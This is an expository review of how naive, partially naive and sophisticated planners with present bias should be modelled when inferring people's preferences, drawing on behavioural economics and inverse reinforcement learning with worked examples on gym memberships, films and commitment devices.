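# Naive, Partially Naive and Sophisticated Planners as Models for Inferring What People Want

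## Inferring what people want from choices biased toward the present

Reward inference means estimating a person's utility function, a numerical account of what the person values, from observed behavior. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to an untried tax or price. Computer scientists use it so that a machine can act on people's preferences without anyone having to specify them. Both need an assumption about how utilities lead to choices, usually that people weigh the future consistently and carry out their plans. Many people do neither, because they overweight the present. Only some of them foresee that they will overweight it again tomorrow. Whether they foresee this affects what they choose, and therefore what an observer should infer about their utilities.

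Gym memberships are a well-documented case. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, a 2006 study by the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier, matched the contracts of 7,752 members at three New England health clubs to their daily attendance. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, even though the clubs also sold a ten-visit pass for $100. Eighty percent of these members would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss over a whole membership was about $600.

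These members may be paying the extra $7 a visit for one of three reasons. If they have no present bias and forecast their own attendance correctly, something about the contract must be worth the money to them, perhaps because they dislike paying each time or take some pride in belonging. If they know they will be tempted to stay home, they may have chosen the flat fee to encourage themselves to go, since it makes each further visit free. In that case, they value exercise more than their attendance suggests. The third possibility is that they expected to go more often than they do. They would then also value exercise more than their attendance suggests, but they would get nothing for the extra money. An adviser would suggest no change to the first kind of member, look for a stronger incentive to exercise for the second, and suggest the ten-visit pass to the third.

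DellaVigna and Malmendier lean toward overoptimistic forecasts as the explanation. In their shopping mall survey, health club users predicted 9.5 visits for the coming month, while attendance records show an average of 4.17. The survey was small (48 respondents), and the respondents were not the people in the attendance records. Still, the study is a clear warning to anyone who infers preferences from contracts alone, because if we assume that members forecast correctly, the contracts imply that monthly members go at least twice a week.

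### Running an observation model backwards

Every method of reward inference contains an observation model, the assumed rule that turns a person's utilities into behavior. The learner, a researcher or a program, inverts that rule to look for utilities that would have produced the recorded behavior. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define the problem this way. When the behavior is a sequence of actions, machine-learning researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice estimation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate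 how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

People do not choose the same thing every time, so an observation model needs some noise. The usual choice is softmax, which gives action a the probability

P(a) = exp(α·Q(a)) / Σ exp(α·Q(a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q(a) is the total value of an action, counting its utility now and its discounted consequences later. At α = 0 the person chooses at random. As α grows, the person picks the best action more and more reliably. Taking logarithms gives the form that a learner inverts: the log of the odds between two actions equals α times the difference in their values. Observed frequencies therefore reveal differences in Q. Getting from those differences to utilities takes further assumptions.

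Economists and machine-learning researchers interpret the noise differently. In the economic interpretation, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see the passing circumstances that affect them. Much of the machine-learning work treats the randomness as error, or as a built-in preference for mixing. Neither interpretation accounts for a mistake that always goes in the same direction. For any α above zero, a softmax chooser picks the better of two options more than half the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that can explain mistakes only as noise must conclude that this person prefers smoking.

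The same problem arises in training language models on human judgments, where developers typically fix one noise parameter for all annotators and comparisons. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead use a second language model to flag judgments that look biased, and give those less weight. This limits the harm from biased judgments, but a learner that models the bias and knows its direction can still learn from them.

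### Present bias

The standard model of a bias toward the present is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At time t the person ranks plans by

U(t) = u(t) + β·[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …],

where u(t) is the utility the person experiences in period t. The long-run discount factor δ does the ordinary work of discounting, period by period. The present bias β multiplies everything later than now by the same extra amount. With β = 1 the extra discount disappears and the formula becomes exponential discounting. A lower β means more bias.

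If β = 0.8 and δ = 1, a person offered 100 units of utility today or 110 tomorrow values tomorrow's 110 at only 88, and so takes the 100. If both offers come thirty days later, the 100 counts for 80 and the 110 for 88, so the person prefers to wait. But when day 30 arrives, the 110 is again worth only 88, and the person switches to the 100. This is a preference reversal, and it happens even though only the date has changed. In the lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) offered the audience a similar choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, then between the same pair delayed by a week.

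*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) stresses that discounting applies to when people experience utility, not when they receive money. Someone who can freely borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more, however impatient they are.

Exponential discounting is the only time-consistent form, meaning the only one under which a plan that looks best today will still look best later. This result goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956). Let D(x) be the weight on utility x periods away. A person prefers a smaller reward at delay x to a larger one at delay x + 1 when the smaller divided by the larger exceeds D(x+1)/D(x). For that preference to stay the same as time passes, whatever the two rewards are, D(x+1)/D(x) has to be the same at every delay, which happens only when D(x) is a single number raised to the power x. Phelps and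 Pollak used the β, δ weights in 1968 as an example of inconsistent preferences. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson used this kind of discounting to explain why consumers might want to keep their savings in assets that are slow to sell, and the model spread through economics from his work.

Lowering δ is a poor way to capture impatience, as a calculation by O'Donoghue and Rabin shows. If someone cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow, and discounts exponentially, then utility a year away has a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026. Nobody cares forty times as much about now as about next year. A separate β allows for noticeable impatience over a day without absurd impatience over a decade. This problem often does not come up in machine learning because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, researchers there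 tend to treat the discount factor as a tuning parameter that keeps infinite sums finite, not as a claim about anyone's preferences.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting approximates an older model from psychology. In true hyperbolic discounting, utility at delay x has weight 1/(1 + kx), where k sets the strength of the effect. Evans and colleagues use this form. Skalse and Abate use it in their examples, but most of their theorems cover any discount function. Both models generate preference reversals, but at different times. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a person offered 100 units at some date or 110 a day later prefers the 100 whenever it is less than nine days off. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.8 and δ = 1, the person prefers the 100 only when it is available immediately, because the bias favors only the present.

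O'Donoghue and Rabin think the β, δ form is closer to the psychology. In their view, experiments that delay every payoff and find little departure from exponential discounting support it, but they concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the two models. A preference reversal does not by itself prove either model right, because *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) obtains the same pattern from a discount rate that varies at random.

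The symbols are a trap for anyone reading across these fields, since β has at least three meanings.

| Symbol here | Quantity | Notation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| β | Present bias | |
| δ | Long-run discount factor | β in Rawat and Rust; γ in Skalse and Abate |
| β̂ | Perceived present bias: the β a person expects to have in future | β̃ in some papers |
| α | Softmax parameter (higher means less noise) | β in Horter and colleagues and in Skalse and Abate; 1/σ in Rawat and Rust |

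In machine-learning papers a "low β" usually means a noisy chooser. Here it means a strongly present-biased one, who may be perfectly reliable.

### What the bias does to the inference

In the gym example, the same attendance record can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a member would be better off exercising, depending on how much present bias the learner assumes. A member who goes 4.3 times in a 30-day month goes on about 14 percent of days. If we model only the daily decision whether to go, softmax with α = 1 puts the value of going about 1.8 units below the value of staying home. For illustration, we assume that a visit takes 5 units of effort now and brings a health benefit later, with δ = 1. A learner that assumes no present bias infers a benefit of 3.2 units, so a visit is not worth the effort. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 infers a benefit of 6.4 units, because the member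 gives the benefit only half its weight when deciding. By that estimate, every visit is worth the effort and the member is missing most of them.

That calculation needed only a discount function, because after making the effort the member had nothing more to decide before the benefit arrived. The value of buying the membership, however, depends on whether the buyer will later use it, so the buyer needs to forecast his or her own behavior. Under exponential discounting, a person will carry out the plan that is best today, so no separate forecast is needed. The standard models can therefore use one value function both for how much a person cares about the future and for what the person expects to do then. With present bias, these two have to be modeled separately. Evans and colleagues note that a discount function alone does not determine how someone plans.

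Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym problem. Buying a membership has utility −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results one period later +30. Going home at any point has utility 0. They use hyperbolic weights, but β = 0.5 and δ = 1 give the same pattern. At the time of purchase, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6, which is better than going home. Once the person is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, which is worse than going home.

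Three planners with the same utilities and the same discounting can behave differently. A naive planner, who expects no present bias in future, buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated planner, who predicts the bias correctly, foresees that they would not use the membership and does not buy it. A resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan whatever later selves prefer, buys the membership and exercises.

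In the reverse of this example, a learner knows the two costs and β, sees someone turn down the membership, and must infer how much that person values the results of exercise. If the person is naive, the results must be worth less than 18 units to them, since above that the plan would have looked attractive. If the person is sophisticated, the results could be worth anything up to 32, the point at which they would follow through. The true value in the example is 30, so a learner that wrongly assumes naivety rules out the true value, and more observations of the same choice would only make it more confident.

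(This toy gym has no pay-per-visit option, so a membership cannot serve as a push to go more often. In the real clubs it could, which is why some of the buyers there may have been sophisticated.)

Whether people foresee their own present bias can greatly affect their behavior. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a gym member's last visit and the end of the monthly contract, though cancelling took only a written note or a word at the desk. DellaVigna and Malmendier calibrated a model of a member who would save $1 a day by cancelling but faces an immediate hassle equivalent to about $15. A sophisticated member with β = 0.8 cancels after about five days, and even with β = 0.5 the expected delay is under fifteen days. A naive member with β = 0.7 takes more than sixty days, in line with the observed delay, because each day cancelling tomorrow looks better than cancelling today. This match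 is sensitive to how much the hassle varies from day to day, and people who overestimate their future efficiency would behave similarly. But no plausible amount of present bias produced delays that long in the sophisticated model.

A learner watching a present-biased person therefore has to infer what the person values, how strong the bias is, and how much of it the person foresees. Can it infer all three from choices alone, or does it need other data, such as people's predictions about themselves or what they will pay to restrict their own options? How wrong are the inferred utilities if the learner misjudges the person's foresight? People may also learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on inference from imperfect humans assumes that their behavior follows a fixed rule, but someone who has wasted three memberships may think differently about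 a fourth. Even a learner that answered all these questions correctly would still have to decide which preferences to treat as what the person wants, because the person wanted one thing when buying the membership and another when staying home.

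## Naive and sophisticated planners: definitions and predicted behavior

The buyer in the gym example had to forecast only one later decision, whether to exercise, but most plans involve several. A person's choice today then depends on what they expect to do tomorrow, which depends on what they expect to want the day after. An observation model for a present-biased person has to account for the whole series of decisions, and a single two-step procedure does this for every degree of foresight.

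### Forecast, then choose

Economists treat a present-biased person as a succession of selves, one for each period. Each self controls only the current action. To find out what the person does:

1. Forecast. Start from the last period and work backward, finding what each later self would do if its present bias were β̂, the bias the person expects to have.
2. Choose. Take the action that is best today given that forecast, using the true present bias β.

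In symbols, let x be the person's situation and x′ the situation that an action leads to. Then

ŝ(x) = the action a that maximizes u(x, a) + β̂·δ·W(x′)

s(x) = the action a that maximizes u(x, a) + β·δ·W(x′)

W(x) = u(x, ŝ(x)) + δ·W(x′),

where ŝ is the forecast, s is the actual behavior, and W is the value of everything from x onward if the person behaves as forecast. W contains no present bias of its own, because β applies only once, between today and everything later.

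A sophisticated planner, or sophisticate, has β̂ = β, a naive planner, or naif, has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive planner has β̂ between β and 1. Naifs expect their later selves to make trade-offs between future dates as they do today, so they expect to carry out whatever plan looks best now.

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin call the resulting behavior a perception-perfect strategy, meaning that in every period the person takes the best action given their current preferences and current beliefs about their future behavior. They define it separately for naifs and sophisticates. The two-step version, which works for any β̂, follows Sarver's lecture slides, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024). A strategy has to cover every period, including those the person never reaches, because expectations about those periods affect earlier choices.

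Strotz called sophistication "consistent planning." A person who knows that they will abandon some plans should pick the best plan among those they will actually follow.

No value of β̂ produces a resolute planner. A resolute planner starts with the same plan as a naif but never goes back to step 2. The philosopher Edward McClennen formalized this idea. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that resolute people foresee that they will want to change their minds and decide in advance to act on their first evaluation. Naifs do not foresee any conflict.

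Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, compare the resolute planner to Ulysses tied to the mast, and the sophisticate to a Ulysses who sails home by another route. The comparison is loose, since a sophisticate would use a rope if one were available, and a truly resolute sailor would not need it. They looked for these types among people choosing under risk, where inconsistency can arise from the way people weigh probabilities. Subjects divided €40 between two chance outcomes, saw which one came up, and then divided the amount they had put on it between two more. Over 27 such problems, most subjects behaved like resolute planners, a significant minority like sophisticates, and few like naifs. An earlier experiment by Hey and Lotito, *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, also found many resolute subjects, but slightly more naive ones and very few sophisticates.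 Neither experiment involved waiting for something pleasant or putting off something unpleasant, so they are weak evidence about how people handle present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider only people who decide afresh in every period.

### Writing a report and missing a film

O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example is someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday. The films on the next four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of utility. The person has to write a report for work on one of these Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose. We assume β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and that the person cannot commit to a date in advance.

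This task has immediate costs, because the person gives up the film at once and gets the reward later. The reward is the same every week, so it cancels out of the comparison. The person therefore compares the full value of the film they would miss today with half the value of the film they would miss on the later Saturday when they expect to write, and chooses the smaller loss. Someone with no present bias makes the same comparison but counts both films at full value.

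| Week | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 against 5 (week 2): **writes** | 3 against 2.5 (week 2): waits | 3 against 2.5 (week 2): waits |
| 2 | 5 against 8 (week 3): would write | 5 against 4 (week 3): waits | 5 against 6.5 (week 4): **writes** |
| 3 | 8 against 13 (week 4): would write | 8 against 6.5 (week 4): waits | 8 against 6.5 (week 4): would wait |
| 4 | would have to write | **has to write**, missing 13 | would have to write |

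In week 1 the naif correctly thinks that missing the second film would be better than missing the third or fourth, and so expects to write the report next week. But in week 2 the second film is the immediate one, and the naif puts the report off again. The naif expects each delay to last only one week, but delays three times and misses the best film.

The sophisticate's column is easier to read from the bottom up. In week 3 they would give in and see the film worth 8. In week 2 they foresee that waiting would therefore mean missing the film worth 13, so they write the report then. They can safely go to the cinema in week 1 because they can rely on writing the report in week 2.

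In week 3 the naif and the sophisticate make the same comparison, because only one later date remains and there is nothing to forecast. An observer can learn about β from a choice between acting now and acting on one fixed later date, but can learn nothing about β̂ from it.

Looking ahead from week 1, a resolute planner weighs the four dates at 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5, plans to write in week 2, and does so. In this task, an observer could not tell a resolute planner from a sophisticated one.

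### One ticket for the same four films

Now suppose there is no report, but the person has a coupon for one film and cannot afford another. Seeing a film is an activity with immediate rewards. They compare the value of today's film with half the value of the film they expect to see if they wait, and choose the larger.

| Week | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 against 13 (week 4): waits | 3 against 6.5 (week 4): waits | 3 against 2.5 (week 2): **goes** |
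| 2 | 5 against 13 (week 4): waits | 5 against 6.5 (week 4): waits | 5 against 4 (week 3): would go |
| 3 | 8 against 13 (week 4): waits | 8 against 6.5 (week 4): **goes** | 8 against 6.5 (week 4): would go |
| 4 | **goes** | would go | would go |

The naif plans to wait for the best film and nearly does, while the sophisticate sees the worst one. The sophisticate knows that they would not resist the third film, so in week 2 they would be choosing between a 5 now and an 8 next week, and would take the 5. Foreseeing this in week 1, they choose between a 3 now and a 5 next week, and take the 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to the prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times. Two players who expect each other to defect in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

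A sophisticate can therefore look much more impulsive than a naif with the same preferences, because they expect to see different films if they wait. In week 1, waiting is worth 6.5 to the naif, who expects to see the fourth film, but only 2.5 to the sophisticate, who expects to settle for the second. An observer who mistook the sophisticate for a naif would think them extremely impatient, with a β below about 0.23, because a naif would use the coupon in week 1 only if 13β were no more than 3.

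A resolute planner decides in week 1 to see the fourth film and waits for it, as someone with no present bias would. An observer who knew β and the value of each film could tell all four kinds of people apart by watching both tasks, but not by watching only one.

### How general these patterns are

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a person does an activity exactly once, naifs never do it earlier than someone with no present bias if the costs are immediate, and never do it later if the rewards are immediate. This holds for any schedule of costs and rewards.

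For immediate costs the proof takes a few lines. Let v be the reward and c the cost of acting in a given period. With δ = 1, acting now (period t) is worth βv(t) − c(t), and acting in a later period τ is worth β·[v(τ) − c(τ)]. Naifs act now only if this is at least as good as every later date. Dividing by β, they require

v(t) − c(t)/β ≥ v(τ) − c(τ) for every later τ.

Someone with no present bias requires only v(t) − c(t) ≥ v(τ) − c(τ), which is easier to satisfy because c(t)/β is at least as large as c(t). So whenever a naif would act, an unbiased person would too. With immediate rewards, dividing by β increases today's reward instead of today's cost, so whenever an unbiased person would act, a naif would too. O'Donoghue and Rabin call acting too soon "preproperation", the opposite of procrastination.

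They also prove that a sophisticate never acts later than a naif with the same preferences, whether the costs or the rewards are immediate. A naif acts only when they prefer acting today to acting on any later date, because they think they could choose any of those dates. A sophisticate only has to prefer today to the one later date on which they would otherwise act, so whenever a naif would act, a sophisticate would too.

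Foresight therefore reduces delay when costs are immediate. When rewards are immediate, both types act too soon, and foresight makes the error worse. Even a slight bias can greatly harm a naif when costs are immediate or a sophisticate when rewards are immediate, because small errors can add up over many periods.

With immediate costs, a sophisticate may even act earlier than someone with no present bias. Suppose a student has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The eventual reward is 12 for a paper written on Friday and 18 for one written on Saturday or Sunday, when there is more time. The sports broadcasts they would miss are worth 3, 8 and 13. The net values are 9, 10 and 5, so a student with no present bias writes on Saturday. With β = 1/2, on Saturday the student would compare 9 − 8 = 1 for writing now with 2.5 for writing on Sunday, and would wait. A sophisticate foresees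 this on Friday. Writing at once is worth 6 − 3 = 3 and ending up with Sunday is worth 2.5, so they write on Friday night, a day earlier than they should. An observer would see no sign of a bias toward the present. (A naif writes on Sunday.)

The sophisticate's behavior can also depend on small details of the situation. Sarver gives the example of a task whose cost grows by half each period, again with β = 1/2. Working back from the deadline, a sophisticate acts in the last period, waits in the one before it, acts in the one before that, and so on. So they act at once if the number of periods is odd, and wait one period if it is even. In this example, moving the deadline from day 100 to day 101 changes what they do on day 1. Sarver suspects that this sensitivity comes partly from the example's artificial certainty. In a 2009 model by Carroll and colleagues, where costs vary at random and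 there is no deadline, the sophisticate acts on the first day that the cost is low enough.

If the person does the activity more than once, naifs still fall behind on unpleasant tasks and use up treats too fast, but the result about sophisticates no longer holds. Suppose films worth 6, 11 and 21 are shown in weeks 1, 2 and 3, and β = 1/2. With one ticket, the sophisticate goes in week 1 and the naif in week 2. With two tickets, the naif goes in weeks 1 and 2, but the sophisticate goes in weeks 2 and 3, as someone with no present bias would. The sophisticate knows that if they used one ticket in week 1, they would use the other in week 2 and miss the best film. Skipping the first film leaves them with two tickets for two films, so they have to see the best one.

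If another film, worth 12, is shown one week before a similar series of films worth 6, 11 and 21, someone with two tickets and no present bias sees the films worth 12 and 21. A present-biased sophisticate with two tickets skips the film worth 12 to be sure of seeing the one worth 21, and so looks more patient than the unbiased person.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest a rule of thumb for more complicated cases. Foresight helps people if expecting to misbehave later makes misbehaving now seem worse, and harms them if it has the opposite effect. For example, smokers who know they will not quit tomorrow have a reason to quit today, but people who are sure they will eventually become addicted may decide they might as well start now.

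### Avoiding temptation

A sophisticate may accept a bad outcome to avoid a worse one. Suppose a person must do a task once in the next three periods, with immediate rewards of 0, 5 and 1 and delayed costs of 1, 8 and 0. Period 3 is the best time. Period 2 is tempting because it offers an immediate reward of 5, but a cost of 8 follows.

With β = 1/2, the person in period 2 values acting at 5 − 4 = 1 and waiting at 0.5, so they act. In period 1, a naif expects to wait for period 3, but then acts in period 2 and loses 3 overall. A sophisticate acts in period 1, incurring a cost of 1 for no reward, because they know they would otherwise act in period 2. In period 1, they value acting immediately at −0.5 and waiting at 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5. Nobody with consistent preferences would act in period 1, since acting in period 3 has a reward and no cost.

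The same reasoning can lead someone not to drink at all, even if moderate drinking would suit them best. If we ignore their foresight, we may conclude that they dislike drinking.

Naifs can also end up with an option that is worse in every respect, but they do so by acting too late. Suppose the delayed rewards are 1, 8 and 0 and the immediate costs are 0, 5 and 1. A naif passes up the costless reward in period 1 because period 2 looks better. In period 2, the immediate cost of 5 puts them off, so they wait until period 3, where they incur a cost of 1 and get no reward.

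Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, builds a test on this difference. If someone is given an extra opportunity to do a task and doesn't use it, its availability can make a naif finish later but never earlier, and a sophisticate finish earlier but never later.

Both effects appear in the cinema example if the person is away on the second Saturday. A naif with a report to write then compares 3 with half of 8, and writes in week 1. If the trip is cancelled, they plan to write in week 2 but end up writing in week 4. A sophisticate with a coupon who is away in week 2 also compares 3 with half of 8, but waits for the third film. If the trip is cancelled, they go in week 1. Having the second Saturday free changes what each person does, even though neither writes the report or uses the coupon that day. An observer can use this test without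 knowing the person's utilities, but must see the same person, or very similar people, with two different sets of opportunities.

### Paying for commitment, and declining it

Sophisticates may also give up some utility for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalizes their future choices. In the coupon example, a sophisticate in week 1 values a guaranteed seat at the fourth film at 6.5 and going now at 3, so they would give up as much as 3.5 units of utility today for a binding reservation. A naif would give up nothing for it because they expect to see the fourth film anyway.

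Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, gives an example of how this demand depends on β̂. Each period, a worker chooses an effort level e, which brings an immediate disutility of e²/2 and a reward of e one period later, with δ = 1. Today the worker maximizes βe − e²/2 and so chooses e = β. But the worker would like tomorrow's effort to maximize e − e²/2, which means e = 1.

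A worker who expects a present bias of β̂ forecasts effort of β̂ tomorrow. Compared with the ideal, the expected loss is

1/2 − (β̂ − β̂²/2) = (1 − β̂)²/2.

A sophisticate with β = 0.5 expects a loss of 0.125, so binding tomorrow's effort is worth half of that, 0.0625, today. A naif expects no loss. Because the expected loss is proportional to the square of the bias the worker expects, someone who foresees half of their bias sees only a quarter of the benefit of controlling it.

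The worker wants to restrict what they can do tomorrow while leaving today's choices open. Strotz noticed that people tend to make resolutions that start next month, and that the United States Army attracted volunteers by offering a furlough that began on the day they enlisted.

Naifs sometimes commit themselves by accident. Laibson mentions people who buy theater tickets early because the show may sell out, and people who buy sweets in small packets because they expect to want only one. Neither purchase shows that the buyer expects a self-control problem.

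Turning down a commitment device does not prove naivety either, because sophisticates do not need one when they know they will follow their preferred plan anyway. In week 1 of the report example, the sophisticate's favorite plan is to write in week 2, and they know they will, so a binding promise to do so would be worth nothing to them.

They may also want to stay flexible. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people do not commit themselves more often. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, gives a numerical model in which a person has a one-hour chore and loses $5 for every day they delay it. The effort cost of doing the chore is drawn anew each day, with every amount from $0 to $40 equally likely. The person learns each day's effort cost at the start of that day, and no contract can depend on it.

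With β = 0.7, a sophisticate waits to do the chore until the first day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. Effort and delay together cost them about $16 on average. A deadline on day one would cost them $20 on average, because they would have to act even if the effort was high that day. They therefore decline the deadline, even if it is free and they know that they will procrastinate. Someone with no present bias would act whenever the effort cost less than $20, and would pay $15 on average. The bias costs the sophisticate only about a dollar, so a commitment device could save them little.

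A sophisticate wants a free deadline only when each day of delay costs between about $11 and $37. Above that range, they would act on the first day anyway. Within it, the deadline never saves them more than about $2, so a $5 fee, or an equivalent hassle, is enough to deter them. When the deadline costs $5, Laibson finds demand for it only where uncertainty and the cost of delay are both very small or both very large.

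In most experiments, only a minority of people accept commitment devices. Those who refuse may be naive planners, people with no present bias, or sophisticated planners who prefer to keep their options open.

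## Partial naivety and how to measure it

A gym member may expect to skip some visits and still skip more than expected. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) introduced a model of such partially naive planners in *Choice and Procrastination*. A planner of this kind might have a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.8.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the person is certain of β̂, though wrong, and expects to keep believing it. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people sometimes realize they are too optimistic. Their analysis only requires that people keep underestimating their self-control problem each time a particular task comes up, even if they know in general that they have one.

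### The report example for every β̂

In the report example, the films the person might miss are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β = 1/2. Sarver solves the example for every value of β̂. The person expects to write in a given week if that week's film is worth no more than β̂ times the film they would miss by waiting.

We again work backward. In week 3 the only alternative is week 4, so the person expects to write in week 3 if 8 ≤ 13β̂, that is, if β̂ is at least 8/13, or about 0.615. If they expect to write in week 3, they expect to write in week 2 only if 5 ≤ 8β̂, that is, if β̂ is at least 0.625. If they expect to wait in week 3, they compare 5 with 13β̂, which is at least 6.5, so they expect to write in week 2.

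As before, they then choose by comparing today's film with half the value of the one they expect to miss if they wait.

| β̂ | Expects in week 2 | Expects in week 3 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | to write | to wait | waits in week 1 (3 against 2.5), **writes in week 2** (5 against 6.5) |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | to wait | to write | **writes in week 1** (3 against 4) |
| 0.625 to 1 | to write | to write | waits three times (3 against 2.5, 5 against 4, 8 against 6.5), **writes in week 4** |

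As naivety increases, the writing date moves from week 2 to week 1 and then to week 4. People with a β̂ of 0.62 do better than sophisticates. They don't expect to write in week 2 if they wait, so they write at once and miss only the worst film. The range of β̂ that leads people to write in week 1 is narrow because of the numbers in this example. If the third film were worth 7, the range would run from about 0.54 to 0.71.

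A learner cannot measure naivety by delay, because the person who writes the report first is more naive than the person who writes it second. It also cannot infer an exact β̂ from one choice, because behavior stays the same over a range of β̂ and then jumps. If someone writes the report in week 4, even a learner that knew β and the value of every film could conclude only that β̂ is at least 0.625, which leaves three quarters of the possible values.

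Observing the same person in a second task helps only if their behavior changes at different values of β̂ than in the first. With one coupon for the same four films, the person goes in week 1 if β̂ is below 8/13 and in week 3 if it is above, but we can already tell which from the date of the report. A second report is more useful if the last film is worth 11 instead of 13. The person then writes in week 2 if β̂ is below 8/11 (about 0.727) and in week 4 otherwise. Someone who writes in week 4 when the last film is worth 13, but in week 2 when it is worth 11, must have a β̂ between 0.625 and 0.727.

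A learner cannot always ignore small amounts of naivety. Sarver proves that in any one task with a deadline, a person whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves exactly like a sophisticate, but how close it must be depends on the task. Suppose β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.55, and the effort a task takes grows by a factor of 1.9 each week for ten weeks. Waiting one week always looks slightly better than acting, because 0.5 × 1.9 is less than 1. The person also always expects to act next week, because 0.55 × 1.9 is more than 1. They therefore wait until the deadline, when the task takes about 323 times the original effort, whereas a sophisticate with the same preferences acts in week 2, when it takes 1.9 times the original effort.

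### When a better option leads to doing nothing

So far, the person has had one task and has only had to decide when to do it. O'Donoghue and Rabin were mainly interested in people who also choose which task to do. In their model, a task has a cost c in the period when the person does it and a benefit v in every later period. The person can do only one task, once, and has no deadline.

A naive planner has β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. Task A takes no effort and brings 11 units per period. Doing it now is worth 59.4 and doing it next period is worth 53.5, so if A is the only task available, the planner does it immediately.

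Suppose the person can also do task B, which costs 40 and brings 20 units per period. Doing B now is worth 68, which is more than doing A, but doing B next period is worth 75.6. The person therefore waits, and because they make the same comparison every period, they never do either task. They would have done A if B had not been available.

This happens because the person chooses a task by its total benefit, but decides when to do it by comparing its cost with the benefit lost through a short delay. From today's perspective, delaying a task by one period saves (1 − βδ)·c and loses βδ·v. For task B, the delay saves 18.4 and loses 10.8.

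O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for anyone with β̂ above β, and for any set of tasks from which that person would do something, there is an extra task that would stop them from doing anything. No extra task can do this to a sophisticate.

Increasing the benefits of the tasks can have the same effect. With δ = 0.8, the naive planner does task A at once even when B is available. If the benefits of both tasks double, the planner switches to planning B and never does it. If the benefits double again, the planner does B immediately. A learner that assumed consistent planning would see the planner stop acting after the first doubling and infer that the tasks had become less valuable.

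O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone with $10,000 of retirement savings in a checking account that pays 1 percent, who could easily move the money to an account that pays 6 percent. Over thirty years, the $10,000 would grow to about $57,000 at 6 percent, compared with $13,500 at 1 percent. The person may decide that so much money deserves a proper search for an account paying 6.2 percent, which would earn about $3,000 more, and then put off the search for years. With only $1,000, they might not delay.

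### Underestimating how strong the bias is, or how often it strikes

People may know exactly how tempted they can be and still think they won't be tempted this time. In *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) model a consumer whose tastes will certainly change, but who believes they will stay the same with probability θ. A consumer with θ = 0 is sophisticated and one with θ = 1 is naive.

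In their example, a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 to do so. After one game, the visitor would pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers single games at $6 each, or a promotion with the first game free and ten more for $49.99. A naive visitor takes the promotion, expecting to play only the free game, and then plays all eleven. A sophisticated visitor pays $6 for a single game and stops there, because another game at $6 will not be tempting.

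We assume that visitors with θ between 0 and 1 place no value on the extra games in advance. The promotion is then worth 6θ − 43.99(1 − θ) dollars to them, so they accept it only if they are at least 88 percent sure that their tastes will not change.

Another visitor is sure that their tastes will change but slightly underestimates by how much, expecting to value each extra game at $4.90. This visitor takes the promotion because they think they would not pay $49.99 for ten games worth $49 to them. Misjudging the value of each game by ten cents leaves them $43.99 worse off. In *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009) reach a similar conclusion about harmful products. People with time-inconsistent preferences do worst when they understand their preferences almost perfectly but give the true ones zero probability.

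Changing the price would distinguish the two kinds of mistake. If the casino cuts the price of the ten extra games to $20, the visitor who expects to value them at $49 now foresees buying them and refuses the promotion. A visitor who misjudges the odds becomes more willing to accept it, because giving in would cost less, and needs a θ of only 0.7 to do so. A learner that used β̂ to explain both responses would predict one of them in the wrong direction.

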